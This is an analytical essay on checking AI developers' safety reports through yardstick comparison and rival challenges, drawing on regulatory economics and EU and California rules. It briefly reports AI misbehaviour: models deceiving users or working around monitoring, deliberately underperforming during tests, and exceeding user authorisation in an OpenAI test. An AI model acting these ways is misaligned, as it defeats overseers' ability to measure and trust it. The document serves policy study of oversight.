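# Checking AI developers' safety reports against their rivals: comparison and challenge

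## The problem of checking developers' safety reports

A safety report is any document in which the developer of an AI model states what dangerous things the model can do, how it behaved in tests, what safeguards surround it or how much risk remains. Developers publish these reports under names such as system card, model card and risk report, and governments have begun to base rules on them. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company that writes the report also wants to sell the model and holds most of the facts needed to check the report.

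A developer's competitors are one source of outside evidence. The leading developers build similar models, run similar tests and follow one another's work closely. A regulator can compare their reports, or let one developer formally contest another's report.

### Why a regulator depends on developers

To find out whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, a tester needs the model, suitable tasks and enough computing power to run them many times. The developer has all of these. It also has earlier versions of the model, as well as records of tests that went badly and of internal arguments about whether a bad result mattered.

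An outsider can test only the product on sale, which is poor evidence of what the underlying model can do. The product refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who gets no dangerous output cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked it. The developer can switch the safeguards off and test the model without them. Developers also use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model.

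Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. This information rarely shows the exact test conditions, whether a result holds outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some developers let outsiders see more, usually under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. These developers can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

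Hiring auditors reduces this dependence but does not end it. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four assurance levels and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

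### What a safety report contains

The European Union has set out in some detail what a safety report should contain. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The relevant part, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers what it calls a Model Report. Most of the report's contents fall under four headings.

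Capability tests measure what the model could do if someone misused it or left it unsupervised, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. Behaviour tests measure what it tends to do, for example whether it deceives its users or works around monitoring. An account of the safeguards describes the measures against misuse and theft of the model, and their limitations. Finally, the developer judges the remaining risk and has to explain why it is acceptable, what the safety margin is, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would stop holding.

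Developers who sign the Code also agree to support these statements with evidence. They must supply all test results that bear on the risks and explain how they ran and scored each test. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the regulator asks. The samples let a reader see whether the model failed at the task or merely ran out of time, which the developer's own score doesn't show.

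California's list is much shorter. The state's law on advanced models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own safety policies (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### False statements, omissions and weak tests

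A report can mislead in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

The simplest problem is a false statement. For example, a developer might report that its model completed 5% of a set of hacking exercises when its own logs show 15%, or that an outside laboratory tested the final model when the laboratory saw only an earlier version. Proving such a statement false requires the company's records or repeating the test. The statement must also be specific enough to be proved false, and developers' statements are not always that specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them, which makes a report of compliance with such a policy hard to refute.

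Every sentence in a report can be true while the report omits something that would change the reader's mind, such as a safeguard that failed, an alarming transcript, or a second run of the test with better tools. Readers can't find an omission by checking the report's sentences, so they have to know from another source what should be there. Some omissions are also legal. SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

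The third fault is a test too weak to reveal what a model can do or tends to do. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out these abilities and tendencies. More computing time, better software tools, extra training on the task or more attempts can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on one attempt in five. A tester who allows a single attempt records success 20% of the time. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both figures are accurate, but the second is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

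A low score shows only that the testers did not get more out of the model with the effort they made. The Code's signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match what likely misusers could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The same requirement covers deception by the model during testing, since a model that deliberately underperforms would make even a careful test look reassuring.

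Understatement means reporting less risk than the company knows of, or would have found with reasonable effort. The definition includes the second case because a company can understate risk without lying, by running a weak test. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption is sensible because few companies would publish candid estimates if every honest mistake carried a penalty. But a developer who ran a weak test in good faith and reported the result accurately would probably not be penalized under that prohibition.

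### Who receives the reports in December 2026

In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives developers' safety reports. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Regulators presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. Other developers may prove compliance in another way.

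A signatory gives the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. The AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the signatory is acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The signatory then sends an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists these powers as requests for information, access to models, and recalls.

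A regulator needs staff to use its powers. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they still endorsed a call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report both to the public and to the state. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies publish a report with each new model. Every three months by default, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the next steps on mandatory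 safety standards and oversight that the state released on 18 November 2026. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency and incident reporting for such models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

The United States has a voluntary agreement at the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the title just means AI. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to monitor them, assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive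 the results.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors' reports go to the board of the company they audited, so the Accord does little to give any government comparable evidence.

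An international agency to oversee advanced AI, which some have proposed, would face the same difficulty, perhaps more severely. Its inspectors would start with what the companies and their home governments chose to tell them, while the companies kept the models and test records.

### Comparison and challenge

Suppose three developers have models of roughly equal general ability. Two report that their models completed about half of a set of hacking exercises. The third, Firm A, reports that its model completed a tenth.

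A regulator who reads the three reports together has reason to question Firm A. This is yardstick comparison, which means judging one firm's report or performance by those of comparable firms. The other two developers, the comparators, have only described their own models and need not know that their reports are being used this way. The gap doesn't prove anything yet, because Firm A's model may really be worse at the exercises if the firm left most material on hacking out of its training data. For the regulator, a discrepancy is a difference between reports that the firms' known differences do not explain.

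Now suppose one of the competitors, Firm B, buys ordinary access to Firm A's model, runs the exercises on it and gets a success rate of 50%. Firm B sends the regulator the transcripts and claims that Firm A's figure is wrong. In a rival challenge like this one, a competitor formally claims to the regulator, with evidence, that a safety report is false or incomplete. Developers have the skill to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though they did so by agreement and without a regulator judging the results.

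Comparison and challenge can give the regulator similar evidence, but by different routes. In a comparison, Firm B wrote its report about its own model and for its own reasons, and anything the regulator learns from it about Firm A is incidental. The regulator's main worry is whether the two firms measured the same thing, which is often doubtful because published reports are so inconsistent. In a challenge, Firm B is accusing Firm A. It has chosen the target, the timing and the evidence, and it may gain customers if the regulator delays Firm A's release. The regulator therefore has to examine Firm B's motives and methods as well as the disputed report.

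Comparison and challenge also differ in which reports the checker can see. The AI Office can compare Model Reports that no competitor will read. A competitor can contest only what it has seen. In California, that excludes the confidential summaries on internal use, which SB 53 exempts from the state's public records law. But a competitor's engineers may quickly recognise a badly designed test, while an official comparing scores would see nothing unusual in the result.

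### Why both need an independent measurement

Neither comparison nor challenge settles which firm is right. If Firm A reports a tenth and its rivals report a half, Firm A may have understated the risk, or it may have a weaker model. If all three report a tenth because they all ran weak tests, their reports will not differ, so comparing them cannot reveal the problem. The weak testing is then a common factor, meaning a condition that affects all the firms alike.

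A challenge poses a different problem, because Firm A can reply that Firm B used unusual software tools or chose its best runs, and the regulator then has to decide whose engineers to believe.

In each case, the regulator lacks an anchor, which is a measurement made independently of all the firms that it can compare with their reports. In the example, a public laboratory would run the same exercises on all three models, with the same tools and number of attempts, and with safeguards off when testing what the models can do. A result of a half for Firm A's model would support the challenge. It would also reveal a discrepancy if all three firms had reported a tenth.

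The auditors under the White House Accord will not supply this. Each company hires its own, and six auditors using different methods would produce six more reports to reconcile. A government body is a more likely source. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has recruited technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the chairs of the EU drafting group noted. It has no regulation to enforce, however. Even a public laboratory needs access to the developers' models, so the Commission's power to demand that access is especially important here.

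An anchor can also be wrong. If the laboratory's elicitation is as weak as the company's, the two results will agree and seem to confirm each other. Good measurements are also expensive, so a regulator can't test every model for every danger and has to choose where to measure. It can choose some places based on discrepancies and well-supported challenges. It should pick others at random, because reports that all agree, and that no rival has contested, may still share the same mistake.

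## What the theory of yardstick competition shows

Economists developed the theory of regulation by comparison for businesses such as water companies and hospitals, where customers often have only one local supplier. The regulator of a local monopoly wants it to keep costs down but doesn't know how low they could go. The company knows much more about this but has little reason to tell the regulator. A regulator of AI developers similarly doesn't know how thoroughly a developer could have tested a model or how much safer the developer could have made it.

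In yardstick competition, the regulator rewards each firm according to how it performs relative to its peers. In the simplest models, this lets the regulator do as well as it could with full information. The assumptions behind those models are roughly true of a water company's costs but often untrue of an AI developer's safety report.

### Paying each firm by the others' costs

If a regulator sets a monopoly's price equal to the monopoly's costs, the monopoly gains nothing from cutting them, because every pound it saves comes off the price. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed setting the price from the costs of identical firms elsewhere. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a short version of his model.

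Several firms each serve a separate market, and customers in every market buy Q(p) units at price p. A firm can lower its unit cost to c by spending a fixed sum R(c), for example on better equipment, and a lower c requires a larger sum. The regulator knows neither how demand responds to price nor how much a firm must spend to cut its costs. It sees only each firm's final unit cost and what the firm spent to reach it.

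The regulator announces two rules in advance. Firm i must charge a price pᵢ equal to the mean unit cost of the other firms. It also receives a transfer Tᵢ equal to the mean sum that the other firms spent on cutting costs. Its profit is therefore:

(pᵢ − cᵢ) × Q(pᵢ) + Tᵢ − R(cᵢ)

Firm i's own costs appear in neither pᵢ nor Tᵢ, so it takes both as given, along with the quantity it will sell. It can raise its profit only by reducing its total cost, cᵢ × Q(pᵢ) + R(cᵢ). It keeps spending on cost reduction until the last pound spent saves one pound in production. In symbols, Q(pᵢ) + R′(cᵢ) = 0, where R′ is the rate at which the required spending changes with c, and is negative because a higher unit cost requires less spending.

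Because the firms are identical, they all choose the same unit cost c. The mean of the others' costs then equals the firm's own cost, so the price equals c and the condition becomes Q(c) + R′(c) = 0. A fully informed regulator would have imposed the same condition. The price covers the cost of production and the transfer covers the spending, so every firm breaks even.

Suppose each market buys 100 units whatever the price, and cutting the unit cost from £10 to c takes 25 × (10 − c)² pounds. The efficient unit cost is £8, which takes £100 of spending and saves £200 in production. If the other firms are at £8, firm i collects £800 from customers and a transfer of £100, or £900 in total. If its own unit cost is £8, it spends £900 and breaks even. If it stays at £10 it loses £100, and if it goes too far and reaches £7 it loses £25. If all the firms were at £10, any one of them could gain £100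 by moving to £8, because it would still collect £1,000 but spend only £900.

The regulator has to leave a firm's own cost out of the average that sets its price. If it averaged the costs of all five firms in an industry, a firm that cut its unit cost by £1 would lower its own price by 20p and keep only 80p of the saving. In *Yardstick competition*, a study for the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) call the average of the other firms a "shadow firm" with which the real firm has to compete.

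Real firms differ, and Shleifer extended the scheme to cover differences the regulator can observe. The regulator estimates statistically how costs vary with a characteristic such as population density, then sets each firm's price at the cost predicted for a firm with that characteristic. If serving a rural area adds £2 to the cost of a unit, a rural firm may charge £2 more. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, has paid hospitals in a similar way since 1983. Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, explains that a hospital receives a flat rate for each admission, based on the national average cost of treating that diagnosis. Medicare adjusts payments for local wages and for whether the hospital is urban or rural.

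This correction requires the regulator to know which differences matter and by how much. Armstrong and Sappington warn that a poor correction can leave some firms in financial trouble and give others large profits. The correction should also use characteristics that the firm can't easily change to its own advantage. A water company can't easily change the density of its district, but a developer chooses its model's size, its training data and whether to let outsiders download the model.

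Shleifer's scheme also discourages firms from helping one another. If a firm's spending lowers its peers' costs as well as its own, the peers' lower costs reduce the price the firm may charge. This could be a serious problem in AI safety, because a developer that published a better safeguard would help its competitors improve and so raise the standard by which the regulator judged it.

### Removing what the firms have in common

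The firms in Shleifer's model face no uncertainty, so a firm with high costs has made too little effort. Usually a firm's results also depend on things outside its control, some of which affect the whole industry. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, wrote that "competition per se is worthless" and showed that when results depend on such things, comparing firms is useful only for the information it yields.

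Suppose a regulator wants to judge how much care each of five developers has put into its safeguards, and measures how well those safeguards withstand attacks. Each developer's score is the sum of its care, its own luck and a common factor, such as a new attack technique that works against everyone's models. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Suppose the common factor has a variance of 16 and each developer's luck has a variance of 4, all independent of one another.

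For a given level of care, a developer's score taken alone has a variance of 16 + 4 = 20. Subtracting the mean score of the other four developers cancels the common factor, which is in both figures. This leaves the developer's own luck, with a variance of 4, and the average luck of the other four, with a variance of 4 ÷ 4 = 1, for a total of 5. A developer that scores five points below expectation is only about 1.1 standard deviations low when judged alone. If it is five points low relative to its peers, it is about 2.2 standard deviations low, which is much harder to blame on luck.

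Subtracting the others' mean would do harm if there were no common factor, because it would raise the variance of the developer's score from 4 to 5. In this example, full subtraction helps only if the common factor's variance is above 1. A regulator could do better by subtracting a fraction of the others' mean that depends on how much it can learn about one firm from the others' results. With the common factor in the original example, the best fraction is 16/17, which lowers the variance slightly further, to about 4.94. If there is no common factor, the best fraction is zero, and the regulator should ignore the other firms' scores.

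However, a safety regulator shouldn't discard the common factor. For a water regulator, a drought that raises every company's costs is a nuisance because it obscures which managers are doing well. But if a new attack defeats every AI developer's safeguards, the public is in danger, even though each developer may still look normal beside its peers. Relative results help the regulator decide whether a developer was careless, but it also needs absolute results, and preferably an anchor, to find out how dangerous the models are.

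### Making a false report costly

In both of these models the regulator observes a result, but with a safety report it may have only the firm's own account. Demski and Sappington (1984) and Crémer and McLean (1985, 1988) showed how a regulator can use one firm's account to test another's. Their method requires the firms' private information to be correlated, so that what a firm knows about itself is also a clue to what its peer knows.

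In a simple example, two developers have similar models, and each privately knows whether its own model is low risk or high risk. Whichever type one model is, the other is the same type 80% of the time. The regulator asks each developer to report its model's type without seeing the other's report. A developer that reports "high risk" receives nothing and pays nothing. One that reports "low risk" receives 1 if the other also reports low risk, and pays 4 if the other reports high risk.

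If the peer is honest, a developer whose model really is low risk expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so honesty costs it nothing on average, while a developer that falsely reports low risk expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3. The payment schedule is the same for both, but the expected payments differ because a developer that knows its own model is dangerous has reason to think its peer's is too. The regulator can therefore make lying costly without learning anything about either model beforehand.

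Armstrong and Sappington make the same argument about costs, where a high claim is the suspicious one because it entitles the firm to a higher price. A firm that claims high costs receives a generous payment if its peer also claims high costs and a penalty if the peer claims low ones. The regulator sets the two amounts so that a firm with truly high costs breaks even on average. If firms care only about their average profit and penalties can be as large as necessary, even a weak correlation between the firms' costs lets the regulator get the truth and leave the firms no excess profit.

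A weak correlation requires very large penalties, though. In the example, a loss of 3 deters a lie only if the lie is worth no more than 3 to the developer. In general, if the models match with probability m and lying is worth B, the smallest sufficient penalty is mB ÷ (2m − 1), with the reward set so that an honest firm still breaks even. For a lie worth 3, the penalty is 4 when the models match 80% of the time, 9 at 60% and 76.5 at 51%.

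Repeated reporting gives firms an extra reason to hide what they can do. A firm that admits it can produce cheaply may face a tighter price next year, which economists call the ratchet effect. A developer could similarly worry that if it shows how thoroughly it can test, the regulator might expect equally thorough tests of every later model. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, found that a regulator can overcome the ratchet effect by making the first penalty large enough to cancel all the future gains from lying. In their model, the regulator has to test a firm against its peer only once. But they assume that a firm's costs stay the same from one period to the next. A developer's models keep changing, so its first report would be weak evidence about the risk of a model it released two years later.

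### Scoring reports against one another

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) applied the idea of correlated information to reviews, such as online product ratings. Often nobody can check whether a reviewer told the truth, but the website can compare the review with another person's. This method, called peer prediction, shows why a regulator shouldn't simply reward reports for agreeing.

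In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers are satisfied 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A dissatisfied buyer will think the product is probably bad, but she will still see about a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If the website pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she will do better by hiding her dissatisfaction.

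Miller and colleagues instead have the website turn her report into a forecast. The website calculates a 71% chance that the next report will be satisfactory if she reports a satisfactory experience, and a 54% chance if she reports an unsatisfactory one. It then scores her on the forecast's accuracy. One suitable score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the report that came in.

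If the dissatisfied buyer reports honestly, her expected score is 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46, or about −0.69. A false report lowers it to about −0.75, because it commits her to an overconfident forecast. Honesty is therefore her best choice as long as she expects the next buyer to be honest too. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, which means that people do best on average by revealing what they really believe.

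The same temptation could arise in safety testing. If most laboratories find nothing wrong with a model's safeguards, a laboratory that does find a weakness will still expect the next laboratory to find nothing. A regulator that treated agreement between laboratories as a sign of good work would encourage that laboratory to leave the weakness out of its report.

Peer prediction probably suits two laboratories testing the same AI model better than two developers each describing its own model. The laboratories' results should be more closely related because they are observing the same thing, and the laboratories have less to gain from a particular answer. Reviewers in the peer-prediction model gain only their score, whereas a developer may gain much more from a reassuring report. In the example, honesty improves the expected score by less than a tenth of a point. If a false report were worth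 $1 million to a developer, each point would have to be worth more than $10 million to deter it.

### How far the assumptions hold for safety reports

Canoy and colleagues set out four requirements for yardstick competition. There must be a market failure, the firms must be comparable, their private information must be correlated, and the regulator must be able to verify their performance. Verification requires that both the figures and the comparison the regulator draws from them stand up in court.

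A company's costs come close to meeting this standard, because accountants can check them against invoices and payrolls. Nobody can audit a model's safety in the same way. The worst harms may be too rare to count, and a year without an incident may mean the model is safe or the developer was lucky. The regulator sees test results, which depend heavily on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities.

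Under Shleifer's scheme, a water company has to cut its costs to earn a reward. If a regulator rewarded AI developers for reporting less risk than their peers, a developer could earn the reward by running a weaker test. Leaving the developer's own figure out of the average it is compared with would make this problem worse, because the developer would then keep the full benefit of any understatement.

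*Competition Between Hospitals* (Dormont and Milcent, 2018) explains that Shleifer's model treats hospitals and patients as alike and quality as fixed, so any extra cost must be waste. A real hospital may have high costs because it gives better care. Likewise, a developer may report more risk than its peers because it looked harder. Shleifer's scheme is safer to use on what an auditor can count, such as how many attempts a tester gave the model at each task or how long the developer took to repair a known weakness. Those figures show something about the developer's effort, but not whether the model is safe.

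Correlated reporting doesn't need an auditor, but it requires large penalties. If an early release were worth $300 million to a developer, the formula above would give a penalty of $400 million when models match 80% of the time and $900 million when they match 60% of the time. Few regulators could impose such fines. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche think large regulated companies can generally bear the risk, because their shareholders spread their money across many investments. They cite California's attempt to have electricity companies charged $9 billion. The leading AI developers are also large, so legal limits on fines are probably a bigger obstacle than the firms' dislike of risk.

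The penalty can also be unfair. In the 80% example, one in five honest low-risk developers pays it in full because a peer's model turned out to be dangerous. Such a developer breaks even on average, which is what matters to an economist, but a judge would see a company that was fined despite telling the truth. Much milder arrangements already face legal obstacles in the United States. Pollitt (2026), in *The role of benchmarking in incentive regulation*, reports that American regulators generally find it difficult to regulate an electricity company on the basis of another company's costs, because the law protects regulated firms against rules that threaten their finances. Those protections concern utilities, but a developer fined for what its competitor reported would still have an obvious reason to sue.

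The regulator also has to know how strong the correlation is. Suppose it assumes that models match 80% of the time when the true figure is 60%, and the developers know this. An honest low-risk developer then expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. It does better to report high risk and pay nothing, so the regulator receives false alarms. A liar's expected loss also falls from 3 to 2.

Miller and colleagues suggest that a website could estimate the probabilities it needs from past reviews. A popular site may have thousands of reviews, but a safety regulator has only a handful of developers, and the models behind last year's estimate may no longer be on sale. Past reports could also mislead the regulator if the developers shared a weak test, because the correlation between reports would then come from the test and not from the models.

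All these results about honest reporting also assume that the other firm is honest. If every developer reports low risk, the payments in the example reward them all, so the regulator needs another way to prevent this.

### What happens to the things nobody measures

Another problem is that firms may neglect whatever the regulator doesn't compare. Medicare's flat rate, for example, lets a hospital keep what it saves on each patient but pays it nothing directly for better care. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks tend to put too much effort into the ones that pay best. As Tangerås recounts, they concluded that financial incentives should be weak when an important task is very hard to measure.

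After Medicare introduced the flat rate, many people feared that hospitals would discharge patients too early. The average stay of Medicare patients fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985. But a 1991 survey of the research, which Tangerås cites, found little direct evidence that care had become worse. One possible reason is that hospitals earn money for each patient they admit, and a good reputation can attract more patients.

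AI developers have a weaker incentive of this kind. Customers notice when a model is slow or makes mistakes, and they may leave. When someone uses the model to carry out a cyberattack, most of the victims are not customers, so the developer loses fewer sales.

Tangerås also considered a regulator that can see costs and has an imperfect indicator of quality, such as patients' assessments of their treatment. He found that it should regulate cost and quality together. Comparing firms reduces the excess profit the regulator has to leave them, and in his model it is best to spend part of the saving on quality. Yardstick competition can therefore improve quality, but only if the regulator has some indicator of quality and uses it. A regulator that compared developers' scores on hacking exercises would likewise need at least a rough measure of what the exercises leave out, such as how the model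 behaves in situations its developer did not test.

Adding more indicators helps only up to a point. Dormont and Milcent describe an American experiment that paid hospitals extra for good scores on quality measures. These hospitals at first improved more than a comparison group, but after five years the two groups had the same scores, and the payments had not reduced deaths within 30 days. A similar programme in one region of England did reduce deaths. It offered larger bonuses, and the hospitals invested more in improving care. The mixed results suggest that the details of such a programme matter a great deal. Even a good programme leaves out aspects of care that are hard to score, and many aspects of AI safety are hard to score too.

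### Electricity networks in Britain and the Netherlands

For more than thirty years, electricity regulators have compared the companies that run the local networks carrying power to homes and businesses. These companies do similar work and keep detailed accounts, which makes them close to the best case for yardstick competition, but Pollitt's review shows that it was difficult even there.

Britain's regulator began comparing its network companies in 1993. The comparison was very successful at first, partly because the newly privatised companies were so inefficient that they could save a lot. The regulator estimated how costs varied with the size of a network and then assessed how far each company was from an efficient one, rather than using Shleifer's formula.

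Before it could do this, the regulator had to make the data comparable. For the review that set revenues for 2005 to 2010, it compared 14 networks, which had seven independent owners. It made 13 adjustments to the companies' figures before the main analysis and checked the results against two other methods. It also compared companies with the most efficient quarter of the group, so that one company with unusually low costs didn't set the standard. In the previous review, companies had to remove only three-quarters of their measured inefficiency by the second year. Pollitt says the regulator's long discussions with the companies created a high degree of trust, especially in how it cleaned the data.

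The comparison still covered only part of what customers paid. United Utilities had comparable costs of £67.1 million, and the regulator judged that an efficient company would have needed £54.8 million. United Utilities' total allowed revenue was about £205 million, so the comparison covered about a third of it. A 5% change in the company's efficiency score would have changed its revenue by £3.4 million, while a one-point change in the allowed rate of return on investment would have changed it by £9.2 million.

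The Dutch regulator tried to move faster. In 2000 it compared 19 companies using one method and one year of data, without checking the results with another method or making general adjustments for local conditions. It turned the scores directly into revenue targets, with only an 8% cap on the annual reduction. Companies below that cap had to remove all their measured inefficiency within three years.

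The companies appealed, and the Dutch competition authority overturned the regulator's decisions, which led to revisions in 2002. The dispute produced 300 court cases. This was surprising because the networks were publicly owned and had no private shareholders trying to protect their profits. Pollitt blames the rapid timetable and the regulator's poor relationship with the companies, which had received little explanation of the process. AI developers have more money at stake, so a regulator that attached large penalties to a first, rough comparison of their safety reports could expect at least as much resistance.

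The Dutch regulator then dropped individual efficiency scores and began setting revenues from the industry's average costs, much as Shleifer originally proposed. To do so, it had to combine dozens of measures of the companies' services into one index of output. Average costs fell at first but have risen since 2017. Pollitt attributes most of the early fall to a lower allowed rate of return, so the fall is weak evidence that yardstick competition made the companies more efficient.

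In both countries, regulators have come to rely less on scoring individual companies. The British regulator's assessment for 2023 to 2028 gives half the weight to comparisons of particular activities, and much of the data in its other models is projected. Pollitt also found that, of 24 European countries, ten used the more advanced methods of scoring efficiency in 2009, but only eight did in 2025.

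He expects any single method to become less useful over time. The largest savings come early, and companies gradually adapt to whatever the method rewards. The networks have also become less alike, as some connect far more solar panels and batteries than others. AI developers' products and methods change much faster than electricity networks, so a comparison that is fair one year may need substantial revision the next.

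Pollitt nevertheless recommends that regulators compare companies, and he sees little harm in trying many kinds of comparison for information. He asks for much greater care when the results determine a company's revenue. This is a good reason for a safety regulator to begin by using comparisons to decide which reports to examine more closely, since a mistaken suspicion then wastes some staff time and a few extra tests. Even this use requires reasonably comparable data. Pollitt found that cleaning the data also helps the regulator understand the companies' figures and is likely to lead the companies to report on a similar basis.

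## Making the reports comparable

Electricity regulators had to make companies' figures comparable before using them. Safety reports need even more of this work, because AI developers choose their own tests and describe them in their own ways. A regulator has to establish which claim it is comparing, which version of the model the claim concerns, how much effort the testers made, and how they scored the results. It then has to record any remaining differences.

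The order matters because later choices depend on earlier ones. For example, a regulator can't decide how many attempts a hacking test should allow until it has decided whether the test simulates a curious amateur or a well-funded criminal group.

### Choosing the claim

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the company's new model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that two independent testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, found no major advance, although the model was good at programming and hallucinated (stated falsehoods as fact) much less than before. These findings don't strictly contradict OpenAI's claim, because nobody had defined "intelligent".

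Developers' claims are comparable when they state the ability, the set of tasks and the result. For example, a developer might claim that its model, with safeguards off, completes at least half of 40 specified hacking exercises within four hours each and without human help. Two developers can both make that claim, and an outsider can check whether either is wrong.

The developers' own risk levels can't replace such a claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts many of its tests under OpenAI's own levels, "High" and "Critical". The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lets each developer define its own levels. It also lets them express risk estimates as a word, a matrix or a probability, so one developer could report "moderate" and another "1–3%", and both would comply. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers in their study below 25% on defining how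 much risk they would accept, and the thresholds often depended on words such as "severe". A regulator that compared these labels would favour whichever developer set the highest threshold for "High".

Readers may not be able to tell what a test measures from its name either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three developers' reports from spring 2025. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Readers couldn't tell whether these questions required the model to recall facts or to plan a series of steps, abilities that pose very different threats. One sample question, with the dangerous details removed, would have made this much clearer.

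Public tests have parts and variants too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traced each published score through up to five levels, from a family of related tests down to the scoring rule. For instance, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" was its accuracy on the advanced part of one test in the MATH family. A rival's score for the whole test would look worse even if the two models were equally good.

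### The model version and its safeguards

Developers often update a model without changing the name customers see, and different sources may list one model under several names, so the regulator needs to know the exact version tested. It also needs the date of the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change. If one developer tested in March and another in November, the gap between their scores may mostly reflect eight months of progress.

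Safeguards can change a result even more. Suppose a model's safeguards block four out of five hacking exercises and the model completes half of the rest. Its score is a tenth, the same as Firm A's in the earlier example, but it might do as well as its rivals with the safeguards off. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a model tested only with safeguards can look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around them.

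The opposite mistake is to treat a result without safeguards as a measure of the product's risk. This would make a developer with a very capable model and strong safeguards look worse than one with a slightly weaker model and hardly any safeguards. The regulator needs results with and without safeguards, and the Code requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

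OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows how easily a model's own behaviour can be confused with the effect of its safeguards. OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what the user had authorised. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI didn't say whether GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards on for this comparison. If it did, they may account for some of the improvement.

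### Tools, time and attempts

Because elicitation affects results so much, testers have to agree on the software, the maximum length of each attempt, the number of attempts, any extra training and any human help. A regulator that compared reports without this agreement would penalise the developer that tested more thoroughly.

Identical conditions can still be unfair. A developer usually builds its tools around its own model, and another company's model may work badly with them. If the regulator picks one set of tools for everyone, it may underestimate some of the models, but if it lets each developer choose, it can't tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the tools.

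A regulator could ask each developer for two results on a test. For the first, every developer would use the same tools, time limit and number of attempts. For the second, each would try to get the best performance it could from its model and describe how it did so. The first result is better for comparing models, and the second is better for judging how dangerous one of them is. Producing both would add to the cost of testing, so the regulator might ask for them only on the few tests that matter most.

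### Scores and error bars

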